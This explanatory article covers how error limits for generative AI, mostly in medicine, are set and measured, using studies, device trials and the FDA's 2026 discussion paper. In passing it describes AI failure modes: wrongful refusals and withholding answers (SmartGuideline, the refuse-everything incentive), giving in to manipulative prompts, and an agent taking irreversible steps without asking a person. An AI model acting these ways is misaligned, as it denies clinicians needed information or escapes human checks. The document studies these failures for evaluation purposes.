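# Setting acceptable error rates for generative AI systems

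## What an error rate is and who decides what is tolerable

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, audio or code instead of choosing from a fixed list of answers. They include chatbots such as ChatGPT and tools that draft letters, translate documents, caption video and summarise medical records. All of them make mistakes at some rate, and whoever deploys one has to accept that rate or do something about it. An error limit is the highest error rate that a regulator, company or other responsible body will accept for a given use, and that body should set it before anyone tests the system. Medicine has long used such limits, mostly for diagnostic tests and for software that does one narrow job.

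Suppose a hospital uses a generative system to draft discharge summaries, which tell a patient's family doctor what the hospital found and did, which medicines the patient should now take and what needs following up. The tool drafts 10,000 summaries a month, and a clinician signs each one. Before the tool arrived, staff wrote the summaries, and 1% of them contained a major error. A major error is one that could change a decision or cause harm if nobody corrected it, such as a blood thinner missing from the medicine list. At 10,000 summaries a month, that rate means 100 with a major error. The hospital and all its figures, here and later, are invented for illustration.

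### How the errors differ from a classifier's

A classifier, the older kind of medical AI, sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories, such as scans with and without a tumour, so its errors are simple to count. Resnik and Hosseini (2024), in *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research*, define an AI system's error as the difference between its output and the correct output. In one of their examples, an image tool correctly labels 98 of 100 pictures, 50 of wolves and 50 of dogs, for an error rate of 2%. Their other example is a 12-line poem about a microwave oven in the style of Edgar Allan Poe. No correct poem exists to compare it with, so a reader can only rate it from poor to excellent, and "correct" comes to mean acceptable or desirable. In their view, the people who use an output or are affected by it define what counts as correct, such as radiologists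 for scans and lawyers and judges for legal briefs.

In a discharge summary, the dose of a medicine is either right or wrong, but two good doctors may disagree about whether three lines on a three-week stay left out something important.

The inputs to a generative system are also open-ended. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, described this for its advisers in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). Older AI models typically take structured data, while a generative product can take free text, or text mixed with images and laboratory results, in combinations that never came up during development. Testers can collect a representative set of scans to evaluate a tumour classifier, but they can't collect a representative set of everything clinicians might type into a patient's record. The FDA has since conceded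 that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for customary testing, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

A generative product may also return different outputs for the same input, sometimes by design, whereas older models are generally reproducible, according to material the FDA's advisers read. To measure the effect of this variation, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in families of four close variants, and put each question to 18 models six times. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On average, the same five models would get a whole family right 85.8% of the time if they had to answer each of the four variants correctly on all four tries.

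Both figures are accurate for the same models, but they count different things. If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. For the hospital, that would mean that some kinds of patient repeatedly get faulty drafts while most get none, and an average over all patients would hide this. The percentages do not carry over to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

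Errors in generated text are hard to count because the text reads well. A hallucination is content that is false or that the source the system was meant to use does not support. The FDA gives the example of a tool that summarises a patient's visit and adds a diagnosis that nobody raised during it. An omission is needed information that the output leaves out, and it is even harder to see because the page shows no trace of it. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026) reports that an oncologist who reviewed answers from systems with high benchmark scores found invented references, missing recommendations, outdated claims and overconfident statements. The paper adds that gaps and errors get harder and more expensive to find as models improve and their answers become more elaborate. A measured error rate therefore depends on the checker as well as the system, and it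 will be too low if a careless checker misses errors.

### The basic quantities

An error rate is the number of errors of a given kind divided by the number of units checked. The unit can be an output, a claim, a decision or a user, and the choice changes the rate a lot. If a hospital finds a major error in 100 of 10,000 summaries, the rate is 1% per summary. If each summary makes 20 claims and each faulty summary contains one wrong claim, the rate is 0.05% per claim.

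An error limit turns an error rate into a rule, for example "no more than 1% of drafts may contain a major error". It needs to be set before the test, because a limit picked after seeing the results will tend to be just above the measured rate. It also needs to be set for an intended use, meaning the stated task, users and setting for which the system is judged. A limit that suits drafts that a doctor signs may be far too loose for letters that go straight to patients.

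Diagnostic testing measures error with two rates, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test detects, so a test that finds 95 of 100 people with a disease has a sensitivity of 95%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears, so a test that clears 980 of 1,000 healthy people has a specificity of 98%. Testers report the two separately because a missed disease and a false alarm do different harm, and because a single figure can mislead. If 1% of people have a disease, a test that declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero.

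A drafting tool does not sort cases from non-cases in this way, but the clinician checking its drafts does, by separating drafts that contain errors from those that don't. If 100 drafts contain a major error and the clinician finds and corrects 70 of them, the clinician's sensitivity to errors is 70%. For human reviewers, this sensitivity is called the catch rate.

The last basic quantity is the upper confidence bound, the highest true error rate that the test results leave plausible at a stated confidence. Suppose the hospital checks 300 drafts and finds three with a major error. The observed rate is 1%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 2.6%, because a tool with that true error rate would produce three or fewer faulty drafts in about one in twenty samples of 300. The results are therefore compatible with a tool that meets a 1% limit and with one whose error rate is more than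 twice that limit.

### Who decides

The maker takes the first step by stating the intended use, running the tests and proposing what level of performance is good enough. For many products, the maker buys access to a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trained, and may know little about its training data or when it will change. The FDA still expects the device manufacturer to evaluate the finished device, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients.

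A regulator then accepts or refuses what the maker proposes, but only if the product falls within its remit, and many generative products do not. The trade outlet MedTech Dive reported that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. A lawyer it interviewed described most generative tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". The hospital's drafting tool would probably fall outside the FDA's remit, because the agency counts help with clinical documentation as an administrative function, and software used solely for a health facility's administrative support is not legally a device. That could change if the tool's drafts began to contain new diagnoses, since it would no longer just be summarising.

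General-purpose chatbots that answer health questions face no review before release. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes the safety rules that developers build into them as self-imposed substitutes for regulation, and notes that these rules reflect the developers' own objectives, which may differ from a health system's. The developer therefore both proposes the limit on errors and approves it.

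The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, sets its own limit, by policy or by habit. It can be stricter than the regulator, and it can refuse to buy. It is doubtful that hospitals can do this well. In comments to the FDA in autumn 2026, also reported by MedTech Dive, hospitals and medical groups wrote that many of them lack the resources to evaluate or monitor AI tools. Provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

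The providers have an obvious interest in that answer, though they are partly right. A maker can test a tool across many hospitals and repair it. But only the hospital can find out that its own staff wrote faulty summaries 1% of the time, or how closely its clinicians read a draft at the end of a night shift. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working, which in her experience is "not always happening", and that hospitals should vet them and use them responsibly. The FDA has left the matter open. According to DHInsights, its questions to the public in August 2026 included what part institutions, clinicians, developers and independent evaluators should each play.

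Courts get involved last, after someone complains of harm, and they usually judge a single mistake rather than an error rate. Two recent cases had opposite outcomes. In one, a Georgia court found for OpenAI in May 2025 after the radio host Mark Walters sued over a false ChatGPT statement that he stood accused of embezzlement. Walters argued that releasing a system known to hallucinate was negligent in itself. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the court's reply that no publisher is negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". The court reasoned that Walters's rule would make a developer liable for every error, no matter how much care it took. Walters also had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual damage, so the case was poorly suited to testing the larger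 question of whether releasing such a system is negligent.

The court also gave weight to OpenAI's warnings and to the fact that the one journalist who read the output knew ChatGPT could produce false statements and did not believe it. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, doubts that this reasoning will last as people come to trust such systems more. If she is right, disclaimers will protect the company less as errors become rarer, because it will be more reasonable to believe each remaining error.

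A regional court in Munich held Google directly liable in May 2026 for its AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear with search results. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that they had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. The court rejected Google's argument that users should check the answers themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). It backed its injunction with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. Google announced an appeal and told reporters that it works to make the "overwhelming majority" of its answers accurate, as Security Management also reported. That claim about the overall error rate may well be true, but it does not help the publisher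 that was wrongly described.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

A system in use has an error limit whether or not anyone chose one. Suppose the hospital starts using the drafting tool without measuring its error rate, and 3% of the drafts contain a major error. Clinicians then receive 300 faulty drafts a month. No committee approved that rate, but the hospital accepts it for as long as it keeps using the tool. The complaint about scarce resources matters because a hospital that can't measure a tool still has a limit, but doesn't know what it is.

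If the hospital refuses the tool, its staff will still produce 100 faulty summaries a month, a rate nobody had voted on before the tool was considered. A written limit lets the hospital tell when a system's error rate is too high. If a model update raises the error rate in the drafts from 3% to 5%, a hospital that has a 3% limit and keeps checking has a reason to stop and investigate, whereas without a limit 5% becomes the accepted rate.

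### Three forms a limit can take

Some limits require the system to do at least as well as a comparator, such as a device already on the market, a typical clinician or present practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) provides this kind of evidence. It compared clinicians who had an AI tool checking their work with clinicians who did not, and found lower error rates with the tool in history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment. The comparison covered whole working arrangements, including the people, which is usually what a deployer needs to know about. Comparing the hospital's raw drafts with summaries that staff had finished and signed would not be like for like. Any limit set by comparison also accepts the comparator's faults. If staff are wrong 1% of the time, a system that is wrong 1% of the time meets the limit, however much those errors harm patients.

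Other limits are fixed numbers that don't depend on how anyone else performs. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) proposes some for chains of language models that grade other systems' medical answers. In its lowest clinical risk tier, the combined error rate must stay below 30%, and a system that exceeds its tier's threshold needs a redesign or extra safeguards before deployment. A fixed number is easy to check and stays the same over time, but someone has to justify it. A limit as high as 30% shows how much the tolerable rate depends on the consequences of a wrong output.

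The remaining option is to set no number and require a person to review each output. The clinician's signature on the discharge summary is an example. This approach also matters for American rules on clinical decision support, which is software that advises doctors. The American Hospital Association notes that the FDA issued updated guidance on this software in January 2026. Human review avoids the argument over what rate is tolerable, but it assumes that the reviewer catches enough of the errors.

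The form of the standard can determine whether a system passes. Suppose 2% of the hospital's drafts, or 200 a month, contain a major error. The tool fails a fixed limit of 1% on drafts. If the standard is present practice, the result depends on how many errors clinicians catch. If they catch half, 100 faulty summaries go out, the same number as before. If they catch only a fifth, 160 do. Under a rule that requires only a signature, the tool passes in both cases, and the hospital never has to find out how many errors its clinicians catch.

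## Deciding which errors to count

A rule that no more than 1% of the hospital's drafts may contain a major error depends on four earlier decisions: whether to count drafts or the claims inside them, which kinds of mistake to include, how bad a mistake must be to count as major, and whether one number is enough. Depending on those decisions, the same software can have an error rate below 2% or near 40%.

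### Claims, sentences or whole documents

Suppose again that each discharge summary makes 20 claims, and that each claim has a 0.5% chance of being wrong in some way, major or minor. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.995²⁰, or about 90.5%, so about 9.5% of summaries contain at least one error. The developer can truthfully advertise 99.5% accuracy while clinicians find errors in nearly one summary in ten. In general, if a document makes n claims and each is wrong with probability p, the share of documents with an error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

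The formula assumes that errors occur at random, but they can cluster, as they did in *Humanity's First Exam*. In a month, the hospital's 10,000 drafts would contain 200,000 claims, about 1,000 of them wrong. If the wrong claims came five to a draft, only 200 drafts (2%) would have any. Testers can't calculate the rate per document from the rate per claim alone, so they need to record which document each error came from.

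The same arithmetic has a larger effect on agents, which carry out a task as a chain of steps. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step finishes 50 steps without an error only about 61% of the time. To finish 99% of such tasks without an error, it could make only about one mistake in 5,000 steps. Agents can sometimes notice and undo their own mistakes, so a wrong step doesn't always spoil the result. For a deployer, counting errors per finished task is usually better than counting them per step.

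Published error rates vary partly because studies count errors in different units. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, lists reported hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest figure matches the result of Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments, each on transcripts of 25 primary care consultations, mostly to compare prompts and workflows for having GPT-4 write the clinical note. Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked each of the 450 notes against its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. For omissions, the doctors instead counted sentences in the transcripts, and marked 1,712 of 49,590 (3.45%) as clinically relevant but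 missing from the note.

If each of the 191 faulty sentences had been in a different note, 42% of the notes would have contained a hallucination. The true share is lower, because some notes had several. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) also reports a rate of 42%, which is the share of GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco that had at least one hallucination. The two studies used different records and graders, so they don't show that the tools were equally good, but most of the gap between 1.47% and 42% could come from counting sentences in one study and whole summaries in the other.

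An error rate per sentence also falls when a tool writes more. If the tool doubles a note's length with harmless sentences, the same wrong dose counts for half as much. The omission rate in Asgari and colleagues has a related weakness. It is measured against the whole transcript, including greetings and small talk that belong in no note, so the notes must have omitted more than 3.45% of the relevant statements.

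A preprint of August 2026 from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, led to reports that a summarising tool built into patient records hallucinates 12% of the time. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), a health-technology company's post about the preprint, reports that an automated detector split 671 summaries from the tool, Epic IP Insights, into 40,452 single facts and flagged 11.79% of them. The 12% is therefore a share of facts. Each summary contained about 60 facts, so an average of about seven were flagged per summary, and the share of summaries with at least one flagged fact could have been close to 100%.

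The post's statement that nearly one in eight facts "was fabricated" is stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers checked the detector against doctors' judgments on five summaries containing 295 facts, and the two agreed on 97% of them. A 3% disagreement is large relative to a 12% rate. If every disagreement was a false alarm, the true rate would be nearer 9%, and if every one was a missed error, it would be nearer 15%. The tool also drew on an average of only 5.8% of each patient's notes, and a count of hallucinations would not include anything it missed in the rest.

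### Which kinds of mistake

Generated text can contain fabrications, which have no basis in the source, or contradictions, which conflict with it, as when a note records no allergies for a patient who mentioned one. Both are hallucinations. A system can also leave out something it should have included, or wrongly refuse to answer when it has the information to do so. Of the hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues found, 43% were fabrications and 30% denied something that was true of the patient. The rest mixed up unrelated topics or asserted a cause that nobody had stated. The denials worried the researchers most, because a reader who was not at the consultation may be unable to tell which version is right.

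A tool can reduce one kind of mistake by making more of another. The British company AutoMedica built SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions by retrieving passages from national guidelines and withholds a response when it finds nothing relevant. The UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, tested it in a trial programme, and *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* gives the early results. In 333 tests, SmartGuideline produced no major hallucinations but wrongly replied 35 times (10.5%) that it could not answer. The baseline model, GPT-4o, produced six major hallucinations in 80 tests (7.5%) and never wrongly withheld an answer. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) gives the same 35 refusals out of 413 tests, or 8.5%. Whichever total is right, SmartGuideline did better than GPT-4o if only major hallucinations count as errors, but slightly worse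 if wrongful refusals count equally.

Suppose a regulator limits hallucinations and nothing else. A system that replies "insufficient information" to every question never hallucinates, so it passes however strict the limit is. No developer would sell that system, but the limit would still give developers an incentive to leave out doubtful information. Take two invented drafting tools for the hospital. One makes a major hallucination in 1% of drafts and a major omission in another 1%, so 200 drafts a month are faulty. The other cuts major hallucinations to 0.2% by dropping anything doubtful, but makes a major omission in another 6%, so 620 drafts a month are faulty. A 0.5% limit on hallucinations would force the hospital to reject the first tool but allow it to buy the second.

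Dividing errors by the answers given, instead of by the questions asked, helps a little. A system that answers 10 questions out of 100 and gets one wrong has an error rate of 1% by questions and 10% by answers. But neither rate counts the 90 unanswered questions as errors. A limit on omissions alone has the opposite problem, because a tool that summarizes medical records could meet it by copying the whole record into the summary.

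Hallucinations and omissions don't have to trade off against each other, though. AutoMedica tested a later version of SmartGuideline after adding drug information that the first had lacked. It wrongly withheld 5 answers out of 436 and still produced no hallucinations, according to the MHRA pilot report. Asgari and colleagues reduced both kinds of error at once. They rewrote a prompt to ask for all important negative findings and for "unknown" where the transcript gave no answer, and major hallucinations in 25 notes fell from four to one while major omissions fell from 24 to 10. Another change, which had the model extract a list of facts before writing, made both much worse, with 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. A developer who says that keeping hallucinations low requires a high omission rate may just need to improve the product further.

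Even the definition of "hallucination" is debatable, because a statement can be true and still have no support in the source. In that later test, GPT-4o hallucinated in 23 of 436 answers, or 5.3%. Twelve of those answers contained correct information that the guidelines did not support, eight cited the wrong guideline and seven contained false facts, with some overlap. Counting only false facts would give a rate of 1.6%. The wider definition makes sense here because a clinician who consults a guideline tool needs to know that the answer came from the guideline. For a tool that answers general questions, the narrower definition may be fairer.

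### How serious, and who judges

Asgari and colleagues defined a major error much as the hospital does. They classed 84 of the 191 hallucinations (44%) and 286 of the 1,712 omissions (16.7%) as major, and concluded that hallucinations are more likely to harm patients. That holds for a single error picked at random, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a patient was more likely to be at risk from an omission.

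These totals also combine results from good and bad designs. The fact-extraction design, which the researchers rejected, produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations. Of their two best designs, each tested on 25 notes, one produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions, and the other produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. They describe their error rates as better than human, based on an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. In their own comparison, clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. Twenty-five notes are also too few to estimate an error rate precisely.

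The choice of graders matters because their grades can decide whether a product passes. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the experiments began with the prompts in the company's own product. Outside doctors made the first judgments, but two of the authors reviewed all of them and scored the clinical harm. This doesn't show that the grades are wrong, but when a limit decides whether a tool may be used, it would be safer for people with no stake in the result to grade the errors without knowing which system made them.

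Many hospitals and manufacturers grade risk by combining how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, a method from ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The MHRA pilot report multiplies the two. GPT-4o scored 3 for likelihood and 3 for severity, giving 9, or high risk. SmartGuideline scored 2 for likelihood and 1 for severity, giving 2, or low risk. The severity score of 1 is based on the argument that a refusal carries no clinical risk because it gives the clinician no information to act on. If the assessors had rated a withheld answer as moderately severe, like GPT-4o's false facts, SmartGuideline would have scored 6.

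Participants in the MHRA workshop disagreed, arguing that missing information can be as harmful as a hallucination, especially when clinicians don't know that anything is missing. SmartGuideline's omissions were visible refusals, so the two views are closer than they look. A clinician who gets no answer knows to open the guideline, but a family doctor reading a discharge summary that leaves out a blood thinner has no such prompt. A visible refusal still has a downside, since a busy clinician may turn to a general chatbot instead, but it should not get the same grade as a silent gap.

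The likelihood scores are not settled either. The pilot report rates a 5% error rate as moderately likely. Asgari and colleagues use a scale that also draws on device standards, but its medium band runs from 10% to 60%, so an error in one note out of ten gets the same rating as an error in every second note.

Whether a system is acceptable can depend on whether the limit counts all errors or only severe ones. In Kornblith, only 33% of GPT-4's summaries were free of errors, but the average harm score across errors was 0.57 on a scale that runs to 7, and only three errors scored 4, the level for potential permanent harm, or higher. A limit on summaries with any error would rule the tool out, while a limit on errors that could cause permanent harm might allow it. The average harm score itself makes a poor limit, because hundreds of trivial errors can keep it low even when one error is fatal.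 Few studies assess severity at all. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

### One figure or several

Accuracy is the simplest single measure, but it can improve while dangerous errors become more common. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist marked in advance which wrong options could lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement, and a second radiologist independently labelled them all. The researchers tested 34 language models on the questions under six conditions.

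In one condition, the models received passages from a single search of a radiology reference site. In another, a system searched in several steps and wrote up the evidence for them. The multi-step search raised average accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1%, but high-risk errors also rose, from 9.6% to 10.3% of answers. High-risk errors that a model repeated consistently when asked again rose more, from 5.7% to 8.0%.

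The rise in high-risk errors is small, about one and a half questions out of 200 for each model, and answers that contradicted the evidence became less common. When the models received a short explanation written by a clinician for each question, accuracy reached 94.1% and high-risk errors fell to 2.6%, from 12.0% without any evidence. Better accuracy often does mean fewer dangerous errors, but a deployer has to measure the dangerous errors to know. Evaluators can label the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question in advance, but when a tool writes free text, someone has to grade each new mistake.

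Averages can also mix errors that matter a lot with errors that matter little. In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) had four language models extract 41 types of clause from 510 commercial contracts, and had another model compare the results with experts' annotations. When the models correctly found a clause, they got its content wrong 51% to 57% of the time. The grader was strict and marked a clause wrong if the extraction left out a single exception. By this measure, the four models look nearly the same.

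The rates differ much more by type of clause. All four models got 65% to 74% of clauses about amounts and obligations wrong, but only 29% to 35% of clauses about dates and deadlines. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B had the same overall error rate of 52%, but GPT-5.2 tended to add conditions that were not in the contract, while Qwen3-32B tended to drop conditions that were. A lawyer checking for missed obligations might prefer GPT-5.2's errors, because a reviewer can see an invented condition and strike it out. No person checked the grader's verdicts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but grading noise is unlikely to explain a gap of about 40 points between types of clause in every model.

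The choice of formula changed the ranking too. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest error rate of the four when Yadav and Gurugubelli counted only errors in the content of clauses that were really there, and the highest when they also counted clauses it had invented. Llama 3.3, the most cautious model, invented the fewest clauses and was the most accurate at deciding whether a clause was present, at 89.0%, but it missed 52.8% of the clauses about amounts. Its accuracy was still high because correctly reporting a clause as absent also counted, as it does for the test that declares everyone healthy.

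Evaluators of captioning and translation often combine errors into one score that gives serious errors more weight. Someone then has to decide how many small errors equal a large one, and a tool can make up for a dangerous mistake by making fewer trivial ones. Setting separate limits for serious and minor errors prevents this, since a tool has to meet each limit. But the test then needs enough cases to judge every limit, and each extra limit gives a good tool another chance to fail by bad luck.

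The hospital's rule counts any draft with at least one major error, whether the tool invented something or left something out, so a tool can't meet the limit by writing less. The hospital could add one stricter limit for the medicine list, where a single wrong line can do the most damage. It could record other errors by kind and by section of the summary, without setting limits on them, so its staff know where to look when the overall rate rises.

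## Limits set by comparison: medical device approval

The hospital's own rule allows a major error in no more than 1% of drafts. Agencies that approve medical devices have no such general limit. They judge whether a device's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use, usually by comparing it with another product, with the care patients get now, or with a goal the maker set before the trial.

### Benefit, risk and equivalence

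According to the MHRA, British law requires a medical device's benefits to outweigh its known and reasonably foreseeable risks. US law requires reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective. Neither law states how often a device may be wrong. Manufacturers instead follow ISO 14971, the risk management standard. They list the ways a device could cause harm, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, reduce the risks they can, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so manufacturers write their own criteria for that judgment.

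Suppose the maker of the hospital's drafting tool finds that one draft in 500, or 20 a month, leaves out a blood thinner. If clinicians catch 70% of these, six summaries a month go out without the medicine. If family doctors notice half of those omissions, three patients a month go without a drug that protects them from strokes. Following ISO 14971 leads the maker to this estimate but does not help it decide whether three patients a month is too many. The estimate also depends heavily on how closely clinicians and family doctors read the summaries, which the maker can only guess until the tool is in use.

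In the United States, many devices take a shorter route called the 510(k) procedure. The maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The FDA then works from the error rate it accepted for the predicate instead of deciding afresh what rate is tolerable.

Comparing each new version with the last saves effort, but the limit can drift. Suppose a hospital replaces its tool every few years, and each version may make up to 20% more errors than the one before. Starting from 1%, the permitted rate rises to 1.2%, 1.44%, 1.73% and then 2.07%, so it doubles in four replacements although no single increase looks large. A regulator can prevent this by comparing every version with the original or with a fixed goal.

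### A goal fixed before the trial

IDx-DR analyses photographs of the back of the eye in a primary care office, without a doctor having to read them. It reports whether a person with diabetes has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. The FDA reviewed it under the De Novo procedure, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, because no predicate existed.

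The IDx-DR trial had two main performance goals, set in advance: a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%. Ten primary care sites enrolled 900 people, and a specialist reading centre used more detailed images to judge who had the disease. Of the 819 people with usable results, 198 had it. IDx-DR detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. The FDA authorised the device in April 2018.

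A system that misses one in eight people with an eye disease can be acceptable, even though it would fail a 1% limit, because of the care patients would otherwise get. The FDA said at the time that about half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year. If 1,000 people have the disease and half of them see an eye doctor who never makes a mistake, 500 get a diagnosis. If all 1,000 have the IDx-DR test at a routine visit, it finds roughly 840, even allowing for the about 4% of patients whose photographs it can't read.

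The trial passed, but with only 198 cases, its result is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 82% to 91%, so the real figure could be below the 85% goal. A goal is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the measured rate or the whole plausible range must meet it. Requiring the whole range to meet the goal would have taken a larger trial or a better system.

### A margin for doing worse

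The MASAI trial in Sweden, which enrolled more than 105,000 women, compared AI-supported mammogram reading with the existing practice of having two radiologists read every scan. An AI system scored each scan for risk. Most scans then went to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, who could also see the areas the AI had marked as suspicious. This cut the number of readings by 44%. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Some of these are cancers that the screening missed.

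The investigators wanted to know whether the arrangement was not much worse than two radiologists, and they had to say in advance how much worse would be unacceptable. They set this limit, called the non-inferiority margin, at 20%, so the arrangement would fail if the results did not rule out a rise in interval cancers of 20% or more.

The final report, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, gives 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the limit of 1.20, so screening with AI passed. It also found a larger share of the cancers, with a sensitivity of 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was the same in both groups.

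A 20% margin on a rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women allows about 35 more per 100,000. Statistics alone can't determine whether that is acceptable, and the investigators judged that a possible increase of this size was justified by the large saving in radiologists' time. The measured rate fell, but because interval cancers are rare, the trial only narrowly ruled out a 20% rise.

The hospital would face the same difficulty. Suppose it compared summaries that staff wrote with summaries that the tool drafted and staff signed, and allowed the second group up to 20% more major errors. Even if the major error rate were exactly 1% in both groups, the hospital would need to check about 23,000 summaries in each before the upper end of the confidence interval fell below that margin. The two groups together would make up nearly five months of its output.

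Both trials could count errors against a definite answer. The reading centre decided who had retinopathy, and a cancer diagnosis showed whether the screening had missed something. Discharge summaries and replies to patients' questions usually can't be checked this way, so device regulators have had to look for another comparator.

### From the 2024 committee to the FDA's 2026 paper

The FDA put the problem to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, in November 2024. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the committee wanted makers to report hallucination rates, error rates, the severity of errors, how much outputs vary between repeated tests, and the upper and lower bounds of performance. It also wanted results for different groups of patients and, for diagnostic devices, sensitivity and specificity. The committee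 did not set an acceptable value for any of these measures, and it warned that makers would find some of the information hard to supply when a device runs on another company's model.

One committee member, Taxiarchis Botsis, asked about thresholds, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024). Bernardo Bizzo, who had described a radiology quality programme to the committee, replied that reviewers would rate performance by clinical skill level and exclude unsafe reports until they met the thresholds. His answer treated the limit as a level of clinician skill.

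The committee's meeting did not settle whether the FDA needed new rules. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed, the device makers' lobby, thought the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its pathways.

The committee discussed generative devices again in November 2025. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sets no error limit for any device. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA states that it proposes no change of policy and leaves open whether the law already allows what the paper describes. The paper contains 26 questions for the public, and Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

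The FDA's discussion paper sorts each function of a device along two axes. One is what the function does, which ranges from giving information to directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a guide by a consultancy that prepares device submissions, gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department carries a lot, even though the device only supplies words, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not make that advice less directive. Among functions that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

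Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, likens the axes to the two quantities in ISO 14971, probability and severity of harm, but the likeness is only partial. The probability of harm depends on how often the device is wrong and how often a wrong output reaches the patient. The first axis covers only the second of these, since a more independent device has fewer people checking it. A device that is wrong one time in 10 can therefore occupy the same place on the grid as one that is wrong one time in 10,000. The grid can indicate how much evidence a maker should provide, but not what error rate that evidence must demonstrate.

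For that evidence, the FDA suggests a "competency-based" approach, modeled on how doctors pass exams and then work under supervision. It begins with benchmarking, which tests the finished device outside the clinic, not just the model inside it. The paper divides benchmarking into ten elements, the last of which applies only to agents.

| Area | Element | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger | Reassures a patient who needs emergency care, or sends everyone there |
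| Safety | Staying within scope | Gives in to a manipulative prompt, or refuses a proper request |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | Sounds certain about contested or outdated advice |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Overlooks a drug interaction |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Settles on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | Gets a weight-based dose wrong |
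| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Uses words that the patient can't follow |
| Generalisability | Consistency | Changes its answer when the user rewords the question |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Does worse with some accents or dialects |
| Agentic | Acting in several steps | Takes an irreversible step without asking a person |

Two of the safety elements count errors of too much caution as well as too little, so a device can't pass by refusing everything or by sending every patient to hospital. Each element could have its own limit, but the paper doesn't set any. It calls for makers to fix acceptance criteria before testing and to use judges independent of both the maker and the model's developer.

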